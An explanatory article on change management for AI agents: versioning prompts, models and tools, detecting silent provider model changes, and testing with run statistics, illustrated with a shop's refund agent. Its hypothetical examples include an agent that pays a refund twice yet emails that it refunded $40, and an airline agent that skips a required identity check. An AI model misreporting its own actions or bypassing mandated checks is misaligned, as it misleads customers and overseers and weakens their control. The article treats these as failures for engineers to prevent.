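# Approving, versioning and rolling back AI agents whose actions are decided at runtime

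## What does it mean to approve software that chooses its own actions?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, choosing at each step which tool to call or what to say. Tools are ordinary software that the model can run, for example to search an order database, make a payment or send an email. Businesses use agents for customer service, scheduling and programming, and they change them often because new models keep appearing and the people who run the agents keep rewording their instructions. Someone has to decide whether each new version may go live.

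Organisations approve changes to conventional software through change management. One person proposes a change, another reviews it, someone with the authority to do so approves or rejects it, and the organisation records the decision. *Configuration Management (CM)*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, lists controls for this process. Under these controls, an organisation analyses the security and privacy impact of a change beforehand, tests and documents the change before finalising it, explicitly approves or disapproves it, and keeps earlier configurations so that it can roll back, meaning return to a release it has already approved. Another control, dual authorisation, requires two people to agree before a change to a designated component goes in.

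Agents disrupt the review step most. At Google, engineers review nearly every change before it enters the shared codebase. A second engineer must confirm that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language checks that the code follows its conventions. One person often fills all these roles. The review stays on file, so engineers can look up years later when code was added and what people said about it. Google describes review as "neither a panacea nor the only check" on correctness, and engineers also run automated tests.

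Reading code and testing it support each other. A reviewer who finds a line that rejects refunds on orders more than thirty days old knows what the program will do with every such order, tested or not. One test with a 31-day-old order can then represent all of them.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that handles 2,000 cases a day and can look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. A reviewer of the agent's next release sees two changed lines. One switches the agent to a newer model. The other is in the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every case, and now tells the agent to settle a case in one reply where possible.

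*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as the combination of a prompt, tools, a model with its version and sampling settings, and orchestration logic, which is the ordinary code that passes messages between the model and tools and decides when a run ends. Any of the four can change independently, so each needs its own version. A reviewer can read the tools and orchestration logic as code. The prompt is also readable, but its effect depends on the model, which is a large array of numbers that nobody can read to find out what it will do in a given case.

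Suppose, then, that a customer writes to say that the lamp in her order arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. One run might go like this:

1. The orchestration code sends the model the prompt, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
2. The model returns a request to look up the order. The code runs the search and passes back the result: a lamp at $40 and a chair at $90, both of which arrived four days ago, with no refunds so far.
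3. The model returns a request to refund $40. The payment system pays and confirms.
4. The model returns a request to email the customer that the money is on its way, and the code sends the email.
5. The model returns a closing note, and the code ends the run.

A trajectory is the full record of such a run, including its steps, tool calls, tool results and final output. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that testing and debugging agents should be based on trajectories, because many failures are visible nowhere else. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separately defines the outcome as the state of the world when the run ends. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

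On a second run of the same case, the agent might first email the customer to ask for a photograph of the crack, then look up the order, refund $40 and confirm. That takes longer but is just as acceptable under the shop's refund policy.

A harmful run can begin exactly like the good one. The agent looks up the order and requests the $40 refund. This time the payment system is slow, and it pays the money but returns a timeout error. The model requests the refund again, this payment also goes through, and the customer receives $80. The agent then emails her that the shop has refunded $40, so anyone who read only that email would not notice the mistake.

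The shop's code is identical in all three runs. Retrying a payment after a timeout is an old bug in conventional software too, but a reviewer might catch it there because a programmer wrote the retry into the code. Here the model generated the retry at runtime, and in another run it might have checked the order for an existing refund first.

### Why identical code behaves differently

This has three causes. The model's output varies between runs, the agent reacts to an environment that nobody fully specified, and its inputs are open-ended language. The causes need to be considered separately because fixing one leaves the others in place.

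Variation between runs starts with how a language model writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software takes the most probable token. Even then, answers can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending one request to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The answers differed because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The batch size changes with the load, which changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round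 as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is sometimes enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen.

This cause can be removed. When the researchers substituted routines that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers matched. These routines are slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Only whoever runs the servers can make this change, and a company that rents its model from a provider usually doesn't run them.

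Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by giving six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, at temperature 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 (1 means identical). The arguments they passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates, were less similar, at 0.69, and the closing text matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Agents got 90.2% of runs right when the order of tools was steady and 61.2% when it was not. Variation in the arguments had no such link with failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign.

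That verdict probably does not carry over to the shop. Much of the variation Yagubyan describes was in search phrases, date formats and the wording of messages, where several versions work equally well. In a refund, the argument to the tool call is the amount of money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated airline service desk as one of its two benchmarks, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation there for every model.

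Their study also covers newer models than Yagubyan's, which date from 2024 and 2025. They ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. They measured consistency of outcome as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. This gives 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that gets the same refund right in three runs out of five scores 0.04. On this measure, even the best recent models were only modestly consistent, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

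Even if the shop's model were perfectly repeatable, the agent would still depend on its environment, because each step responds to whatever the last tool returned. Huo and colleagues point out that tool results can be noisy, incomplete or unexpected, that the agent's own actions change what it meets next, and that one early mistake can spread through everything that follows. If a repeatable model receives a timeout in place of a confirmation, it will respond the same way each time, but no one at the shop has decided what that response should be. The measured effects are milder than this argument suggests. Rabanser and colleagues made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2 and, in other runs, renamed fields and changed date formats, and most models lost little accuracy. They caution that these disturbances are only a subset of what agents face in practice. A payment that succeeds but returns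 an error is a more serious problem than a changed date format.

Language is the one cause of unpredictable behavior that better servers or tools cannot remove. A conventional refund form has a field for the order number and a menu of reasons, but a customer can write anything to an agent. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. The effect on performance varied widely between models, and many that coped with broken tools had trouble with paraphrases. Vague requests make the problem worse. In Yagubyan's tests, agreement between arguments fell from 0.72 on well-specified tasks to 0.52 on ambiguous ones. Open-ended language also rules out model checking, the strongest method in conventional engineering, which proves properties of a system by working through an explicit model of every state it can reach. Bhardwaj judges such a model infeasible to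 build for these agents because natural language makes the number of states effectively infinite.

### What a reviewer can still settle

Much of any agent is ordinary software, which can be reviewed as well as ever. The reviewer can list the agent's tools. If the shop's agent has no tool that can delete accounts or change delivery addresses, even indirectly, then no trajectory will contain those actions, whatever a customer writes. The reviewer can also read the refund tool and confirm that it rejects any amount above $100 and any second refund for the same item. The check for second refunds would have stopped the harmful run at $40. Limits like these, which ordinary software enforces outside the model, make up the agent's permission boundary.

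The same rule is much weaker as a sentence in the prompt, because the model may not follow it. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical airline agent instructed to verify every caller's identity. It skips the check when a caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller is genuine and no harm results, but anyone who guessed a reference could avoid the check in the same way. If the airline's software had kept account details locked until an identity check succeeded, the model's mistake would not have exposed them.

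The agent can still make mistakes inside the boundary. A $90 refund for the undamaged chair, for example, passes both of the shop's checks. To learn how often the new version makes such mistakes, the shop has to watch it work. A behavioural test suite runs the whole agent through prepared scenarios and scores its actions. In shadow mode, the new version receives real cases, but the surrounding software blocks its actions and records them. In a canary release, the shop gives the new version a small share of live work and compares it with the old version before expanding that share. If the new version performs badly, the shop can roll back to the earlier release, but this doesn't recover money or emails already sent.

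### Verified and sampled behaviour

flashdba's *Decades of Change Management. None of It Was Built for Agentic AI*, an essay by a database practitioner, describes a committee meeting to approve an agent. The paperwork is complete. The tests gave somewhat different outputs on different runs, and the testers signed off because everything they happened to see was acceptable. The essay's argument is that change management has always assumed reproducible behaviour without ever writing the assumption down. Take it away, and a test result is evidence of what the system did in testing, which is no longer the same as what it will do in production. The committee's documents look alike whether somebody has validated the behaviour or merely sampled it.

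The essay's division between kinds of system is too blunt. Tests of conventional software also cover only a sample of inputs, and their results aren't perfectly repeatable. Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to tests that pass or fail at random. But conventional software has readable code, which reviewers can use to judge how it will behave between the tested cases. An agent also has some readable code, in its tools and its limits. The approver therefore has to ask whether each claim about an agent concerns the part that can be checked by reading code or the part that can only be tested.

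A behaviour is verified when somebody has shown, by reading the code or checking every possibility, that it holds in all runs, and sampled when it has held in the runs that somebody observed. The $100 cap on a single refund is verified, provided that the agent can pay out money only through the refund tool. The agent's choice to refund the broken item and not the chair is only sampled. If the new release got this wrong in one case out of a thousand, 200 test runs would have about an 82% chance of missing the fault, and the shop, which handles 2,000 cases a day, would make the mistake about twice a day. The approver can sign for the cap as a fact, but the claim about the right item is an estimate, and Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for how much testing such an estimate needs.

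## What counts as a change, and what has to be versioned?

An approver's claim about an agent applies to the tested configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls such a claim bound if later readers can recover that configuration from the system's name, and unbound if they cannot. Conventional software rarely has this problem because engineers can identify each file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file is altered. A company using an agent can hash its own files, but it cannot hash a model that runs on another company's servers, so it has to identify that model by names, dates and settings.

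### The parts of a release

When the message about the cracked lamp arrives, a routing rule picks a model if the shop uses more than one, perhaps a cheap model for simple questions and a stronger one for complaints. The code then assembles a request containing the prompt and each tool's description and schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. The request may also contain retrieved documents, such as the refund policy, and long-term memory, meaning notes the agent saved in earlier cases. Its settings include temperature and, on many newer models, reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before answering. Guardrails, which are separate checks and often models themselves, may block what goes in or comes out. Permissions determine which tool calls go through.

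A change to any of these can alter what the customer gets while the shop's code stays the same, and the person making it may not think of it as releasing software. For example, if someone in marketing extends the return period in the policy document from 30 to 60 days for Christmas, the agent begins to refund orders it would have refused the day before. Someone else might shorten the refund tool's description and drop the words "damaged items only".

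Long-term memory is hard to version because the agent itself writes it. If the agent noted that a certain customer never has to send photographs, it would start her next case with different information even though nobody had released anything. Freezing the memory would defeat its purpose. The shop can instead version the rules for writing and reading notes, and save the notes that each run received as part of the trajectory.

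A release manifest lists every versioned part that shapes an agent's behaviour in a given release. Say that the shop runs Claude Opus 4.5 and is moving to Claude Opus 5.5, both from the AI company Anthropic. Its manifest might look like this:

| Part | Release 14 (live) | Release 15 (proposed) | Differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | claude-opus-5-5 | Yes |
| Model's retirement date | 22 January 2027 | Not before 22 September 2027 | Yes |
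| Host | Anthropic's own service | Anthropic's own service | No |
| Temperature | 0 | Provider's default | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | Medium | No |
| Prompt | Version 31 | Version 32, with the line about settling a case in one reply | Yes |
| Tool descriptions and schemas | Version 9 | Version 9 | No |
| Tool and orchestration code | Build 212 | Build 212 | No |
| Retrieved documents | Refund policy of 2 November 2026 | Refund policy of 2 November 2026 | No |
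| Long-term memory | Rules, version 3 | Rules, version 3 | No |
| Guardrails | Outgoing-email filter, version 5 | Outgoing-email filter, version 5 | No |
| Permissions | Look up orders; refund up to $100, once per item; send email | The same | No |
| Routing | Every case to the one model, no fallback | The same | No |

The manifest shows three changes that affect behaviour, though the shop's staff count only two, the new model and one line of the prompt. The third is the temperature setting. The old value of 0 cannot carry over because, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default. Reasoning effort is "medium" in both columns, but the two models may treat that level differently. Levels can also disappear. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support the level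 "none".

### Changes that the shop did not make

A pinned version is a component, usually the model, that the organisation has fixed to a named version so that it doesn't change without a decision. Some names suit this better than others. Ristea and Mavroudis draw a comparison with Git, a system for tracking versions of code. A Git branch moves on to each new version. A tag is meant to stay on one version, although someone can move it, and a hash can refer to only one version. OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" behaves like a branch. OpenAI updated the model behind it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and recommends other models for production use. A dated name such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 is closer to a tag.

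Providers sometimes change how a model behaves without changing its name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they encoded images without renaming them. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If a shop's agent asks for photographs of broken lamps, the shop's tests from the day before would have been run on a model that understood photographs less well.

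That change was an improvement, and OpenAI announced it. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic caused unintended and unwelcome changes. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

The information that providers publish is a poor guide to how common such changes are. One of OpenAI's older interfaces returns a code called system_fingerprint with each answer, which OpenAI says identifies the configuration that served the request. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. Requests to the four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different codes per name, and no code accounted for as much as a fifth of the answers from any of them. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that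 none of the six names refers to a stable configuration. That is true of the metadata, but OpenAI has not published exactly what the code means, and the experiment did not measure whether the answers changed with it. A new code could mean only that a different group of servers handled the request, with no difference that a customer would notice.

Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. It gave exactly 60 days' notice for Release 14's model, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a shorter period. Its schedule nonetheless gives three months' notice for GPT-4.1, ending on 14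 January 2027.

A customer who rents the same model through another cloud may face different retirement dates, and the host may upgrade the model without waiting for the customer's decision. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on its Azure cloud from 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement. Customers also can't roll back to a retired model, which is another reason to keep its retirement date in the manifest.

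### Testing whether the model is still the same

In the best-known early study of drift, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) ran several benchmarks on versions of ChatGPT. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these were explicitly different versions. The study is therefore evidence about how an upgrade can change a model's behavior, but it doesn't show whether the model behind an unchanged name stays the same.

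To address that, their own test sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token back, along with the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These numbers vary from request to request, so the test averages them over a set of requests and compares the averages with those of an earlier set. It then pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and counts how often a random split produces as large a gap. On small open models, the test detected changes as small as one additional training step. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

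The team then monitored 189 live endpoints, each one model at one host, for more than four months in 2025. They flagged 37 probable changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve. The providers they asked about earlier suspected changes did not reply or would not share details, so there is little outside confirmation. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. One of its dated models, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, showed none in the second half of 2025 but returned 129 different codes to Ristea and Mavroudis the following spring. The periods differ, but the most likely explanation is that most of what the code tracks has little effect on the output.

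The 2026 test by Chauvin and colleagues detects changes to a model without using log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them. The test searches for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes yields one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the prompt then yields only one of them. The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using up to five such prompts with three samples each, and found eight lasting changes. One is confirmed by a public announcement from the host Together AI that it was redirecting requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

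Both tests rely on controls that providers are withdrawing. GPT-6 Astra offers neither log probabilities nor a choice of temperature, and the Claude model in release 15 does not accept a temperature of zero. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only ordinary text answers and is meant to catch resellers who advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. The study's 16 models included Claude Opus 5.5. The test gives a model five trivial choices, such as picking a number from a set, 50 times each. Models differ in how often they pick each answer, so the test compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source.

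Each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. To combine the five p-values, the test averages tan[π(½ − *p*)] over the questions to get *T*, then computes ½ − arctan(*T*)/π. The tangent rises steeply as *p* approaches zero, so a very small p-value on one question can be enough to make the combined p-value small. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, *T* is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. For the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct, and a check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

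The shop could adapt this by collecting reference answers on the day of approval and repeating the 250 requests every night. At the usual threshold of 0.05, it should expect a false alarm about one night in twenty, so it should repeat the test before acting on one. It would have to keep its settings fixed, because a neutral system prompt alone triggered the test with some models. A night without an alarm would be weaker evidence that the model is unchanged than the accuracy figure suggests, because Miao and colleagues measured that accuracy on the complete replacement of one model by another, and a provider's small update may be harder to detect.

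A confirmed alarm means the model's answers have changed, but the shop has to rerun its behavioural test suite to learn whether refunds have got worse. Ristea and Mavroudis propose that providers run the model inside secure hardware that signs each answer and certifies the exact weights and settings. This could remove much of the doubt, but it requires the provider's cooperation and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI services.

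### Replaying an incident

Suppose the $80 refund happened last Tuesday and the shop wants to know why. Sending the same case through release 14 again may not reproduce the fault, even with a pinned model at temperature zero, because batching on the provider's servers can change an answer, as Thinking Machines found. The same servers would repeat an answer exactly if they received the same set of requests, but the shop cannot know which other customers' requests they were processing alongside its own on Tuesday.

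In the Feynman experiment, the most common of the 80 different answers appeared in 78 of 1,000 attempts, so any two attempts had less than an 8% chance of matching word for word. A refund request would match more often because it is much shorter than those 1,000-token answers. But an agent's run chains several model outputs, and an early difference can change everything after it.

The shop should therefore store what the model returned rather than rely on regenerating it. If the trajectory includes the complete requests, the raw outputs and the tool results, an investigator can establish what happened without calling the model again. To estimate how often the fault occurs, the investigator can restore the recorded case up to the timeout, ask the pinned model for its next step 100 times and count how often it requests a second refund. If it does so 30 times, the problem extends well beyond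 one customer's case. This test works only while the provider still serves the model, which for release 14 means until 22 January.

### Sessions that outlast a release

Most of the shop's cases end within minutes, but some have to wait for a person. The agent asks for a photograph on Monday, release 15 goes live on Tuesday, and the customer replies on Wednesday. If release 15 continues the case from the saved history, it will use a different prompt and model from the ones that produced that history.

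van Dongen and Guardiani (2026), in *Updating AI Agents safely in production*, show how this can go wrong. A fraud-detection agent calls a tool that scores a transaction's risk from 0 to 10, and the tool returns 8, which is highly suspicious. Before the score reaches the model, the company deploys a version that scores from 0 to 100. The agent resumes with its old history, where the score is still 8, and with the new tool description, under which 8 out of 100 is nearly harmless. It lets the transaction through, and no error appears. Each version would have passed its own tests. Similar trouble arises if a person grants an approval under one policy and the agent then relies on it under another, or if the history mentions a tool that no longer exists.

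Restate's post recommends making every deployment an immutable snapshot of the code, prompts, tool definitions, schemas, guardrails and model configuration. Each session finishes on the snapshot it started on, while new sessions use the latest one. Old snapshots must therefore remain available, possibly for weeks, and somebody has to keep them patched. Staff can still move a session to a newer release, for example to escape a serious bug. The post promotes Restate's own product and offers no measurements, but the fraud example is convincing without them.

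Other platforms leave the choice to the customer. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has allowed customers of its Agents API, a service for building and running agents, to replace the tools in an existing session. Changes to a customer's own tools take effect at the next model call. This helps if a tool is broken, but it makes the fraud scenario easy to recreate.

Tying everything to the starting release would be a mistake too. If the shop discovers a refund fraud and cuts its limit from $100 to $50, it will want the new limit to apply to every open case immediately. The shop should probably keep the prompt, tool descriptions and anything else the model uses to interpret its history fixed for each case, but apply stricter permissions immediately, since ordinary code enforces them regardless of what the model has understood. A case still waiting on release 14 when its model is retired will have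 to move to another release.

### What the cloud providers recommend

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises companies that build agents to version system prompts, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries. Each version should have a number, a description of the change, its author and a reference to its evaluation results. The guidance warns against treating prompt changes as low-risk merely because they involve no code. Teams should also designate a known-good version as a baseline, since the previous version may be an hour old and unproven.

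That list omits the model, retrieved documents and long-term memory. AWS's companion page on release pipelines, *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, is broader but vaguer. It recommends versioning all deployment artifacts and labeling each set with the pipeline run that produced it. This is recommended practice, not a finding. AWS asserts that teams with versioning and tested rollback recover in minutes while others spend hours, but it supplies no data, and many of the steps use products it sells.

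Providers also differ on where to store prompts. AWS recommends its own prompt-management product. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its prompt-storage service and told customers to move their prompts into their application code. For the shop, keeping prompts in its own codebase looks safer, because they go through the same review as the code and don't depend on a provider's product plans.

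The vendors differ more sharply on who decides when the model changes. Amazon assumes in its advice that the customer decides. Microsoft's automatic upgrades on Azure moved that decision to the platform as the retirement date approached. An upgrade keeps a neglected agent running, possibly on a model nobody at the company has tested with refunds. Requests to Anthropic's retired models fail, which is more disruptive but hard to overlook. For an agent that can pay out money, an outage is probably better than an untested upgrade.

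## What can a behavioural test suite show, and how many runs does it need?

Release 15 changes the shop's model, its temperature setting and one line of its prompt. A behavioural test suite shows the shop how those changes affect refunds before any customer uses the new version.

### Building the suite

For Bhardwaj, a scenario consists of an input, a list of properties that an acceptable run must have, and an evaluator that checks whether a run has them. Software testers call the evaluator an oracle. In the cracked lamp example, the input is the customer's message and the order it refers to. An acceptable run ends with one $40 refund for the lamp and an email stating the same amount.

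The tests can't pay out real money, so the agent needs a simulated environment with a database of invented orders, a payment system that only records refunds, and a mailbox that delivers nothing. If the agent may ask questions, a script or another language model plays the customer. The simulated tools need exactly the same descriptions as the real ones. They should also be able to fail, because a simulator that always responds promptly would never reproduce the timeout that led to the $80 refund.

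Many suites probably lack such a scenario. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered qualities such as security, performance and resilience, and most of those covered security. They add that agent frameworks rarely offer a way to inject faults.

Scenarios can come from real cases, past incidents and deliberate attacks. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a suite for a company's marketing assistant, which was still used only internally. The suite grew from 59 scenarios to 133 in four weeks as the team added odd cases from its own use, failures from earlier test runs, and hostile prompts. The scenarios covered ordinary requests, tasks needing several tools or several turns, questions that might lead the assistant to invent a feature, and attempts to make it break its rules. In the same way, the shop would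 turn last Tuesday's $80 refund into a permanent scenario.

### Oracles and their errors

An oracle can inspect the final state, the trajectory or the text. Huo and colleagues note that two agent benchmarks, τ-bench and OSWorld, check the final state. In the shop's suite, such a check would look for exactly one refund of $40 in the simulated payment records. It would accept any sensible route to that result, including the run in which the agent first asks for a photograph, and it would catch the $80 refund even though the email mentions only $40.

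But some mistakes leave the final state looking correct. The agent might open another customer's order on the way, or refund the right amount without having looked anything up. To catch these, the oracle has to check the trajectory. Such checks are easy to make too strict. For example, a rule that demands a lookup, a refund and an email in that order would fail the run with the photograph. Forbidding particular steps, such as a refund before any lookup, is usually safer than prescribing one correct path. The oracle also has to check the text, since an email that promises a $20 voucher commits the shop to something that no database records.

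Ordinary code, a person or another model can do the judging. Code costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it repeats its author's oversights. A rule that checks the email for "$40" would wrongly fail "40 dollars" and wrongly pass "we cannot refund the $40". People can recognise faults nobody anticipated, but they are slow and they disagree with each other. A model can read thousands of emails, but its verdicts may vary between runs and it may miss the same faults as the model it is judging.

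Maiorano compared all three on 60 recorded cases, 40 that the automated checks had passed and 20 that they had failed. Two people and a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed the responses without seeing the checks' verdicts.

| Pair | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 83% | 0.36 |
| Model judge and first person | 80% | 0.44 |
| Model judge and second person | 73% | 0.15 |
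| Model judge and automated checks | 63% | 0.13 |
| First person and automated checks | 67% | 0.17 |
| Second person and automated checks | 63% | 0.00 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If *a* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The automated checks passed 40 of the 60 cases and the model judge accepted 44. Raters who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 57.8% of cases. The checks and the judge agreed on 63.3%, so kappa is (0.633 − 0.578)/(1 − 0.578), or 0.13.

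The checks and the judge were largely measuring different things, so the low kappa is less alarming than it seems. Of the 20 cases that failed the checks, 16 had taken too long and four had routing or measurement faults, none of which shows in the text of a response. The judge accepted 13 of these 20. It also rejected nine cases that had passed the checks, for faults such as cut-off answers, invented product features and replies in the wrong language. A suite with only the checks or only the judge would miss much of what the other finds.

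The published agreement figures imply that the first person also rejected six of the 40 cases that had passed, and that the second rejected four. If people rejected passing cases at the same rates across the whole suite, the assistant's average success rate would be between 83% and 88%, rather than the 97.9% that the automated checks gave. Sixty cases from one system are too few to show which kind of oracle is best, and the judge came from the same model family as the assistant, but the sample is enough to show that a pass rate depends heavily on who or what decides what passes.

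### What a clean result proves

Suppose release 15 completes 300 runs and the oracle finds no failure. If each run fails with probability *p*, *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which *n* runs without a failure would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3.

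With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 1%, which at 2,000 cases a day means 20 customers a day. The actual rate may be much lower. To bring the bound down to one customer a day, the shop would need 6,000 clean runs. If one of the original 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

These figures hold only if the scenarios resemble the shop's real cases in kind and proportion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say any prediction from testing depends on this condition. The same program can be reliable for one set of users and unreliable for another, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability for one set from its reliability for the other.

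They also warn that reliability models generally assume a fix works, although a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. The only way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the program for a long time again. This warning applies even more to agents. If the shop finds one failure in 300 runs and rewords the prompt to fix it, the other 299 runs tested a different agent, so the count should restart from zero.

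Littlewood and Strigini give another way to read a clean result. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and has watched it run for a time *t*₀ without failure, the chance that it survives a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. After 300 clean runs, then, the shop's agent has an even chance of making its first mistake within the next 300 cases, which is less than four hours' work. Its chance of handling a full day's 2,000 cases without a mistake is 300/2,300, or 13%.

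### Very low failure rates

Engineers ran into the limits of this method long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

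They also tried to shorten the testing by extrapolating the improvement as faults are fixed. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% after the programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges the same difficulty at very high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a self-driving car would need to cover in testing.

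The shop might need to show only that the agent makes at most one serious refund mistake a year. At 730,000 cases a year, that takes about 2.2 million clean runs, which a large cluster of simulators could manage at some expense. The result would be only as good as the simulation. If the simulated payment system never times out after paying, for example, the runs provide no evidence about the double refund. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now mattered more.

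A good record with earlier releases gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If all 14 of the shop's releases had gone well, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that release 15 is bad. Even this estimate assumes that the releases are alike, and a release that swaps the model may not be much like earlier ones.

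The shop is therefore better off relying on limits in code, such as the $100 cap, to prevent rare and costly mistakes. Testing can focus on mistakes that the permission boundary lets through and that happen often enough for a suite to find.

### Detecting a regression

Usually the shop only needs to know whether release 15 is worse than release 14. Both versions will fail some runs, so the shop must distinguish a real drop in the success rate from luck. It has to choose the smallest drop it cares about, the chance of a false alarm it will accept, and the power of the test, which is the chance of detecting a drop of that size. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm and 90% power.

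Let *p*₀ be the old success rate and *p*₁ the lower one that the shop wants to detect. If it knows *p*₀ exactly, it needs about

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.282√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

runs of the new version. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. If it has to measure both rates, each version needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

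runs, which is the formula that Bhardwaj uses for regressions.

| Fall in success rate | Extra failures a day at the shop | Runs if the old rate is known | Runs per version if both are measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 100 | 215 |
| 90% to 85% | 100 | 360 | 745 |
| 95% to 90% | 100 | 220 | 470 |
| 99% to 98% | 20 | 1,180 | 2,530 |

To detect a fall half as large in the success rate, a suite needs roughly four times as many runs. A suite that reliably detects 200 extra failures a day may therefore miss 20. If the shop tests release 14 many times, it will know the old rate almost exactly and can roughly halve the number of new runs. It can only do this until 22 January, when the provider retires release 14's model.

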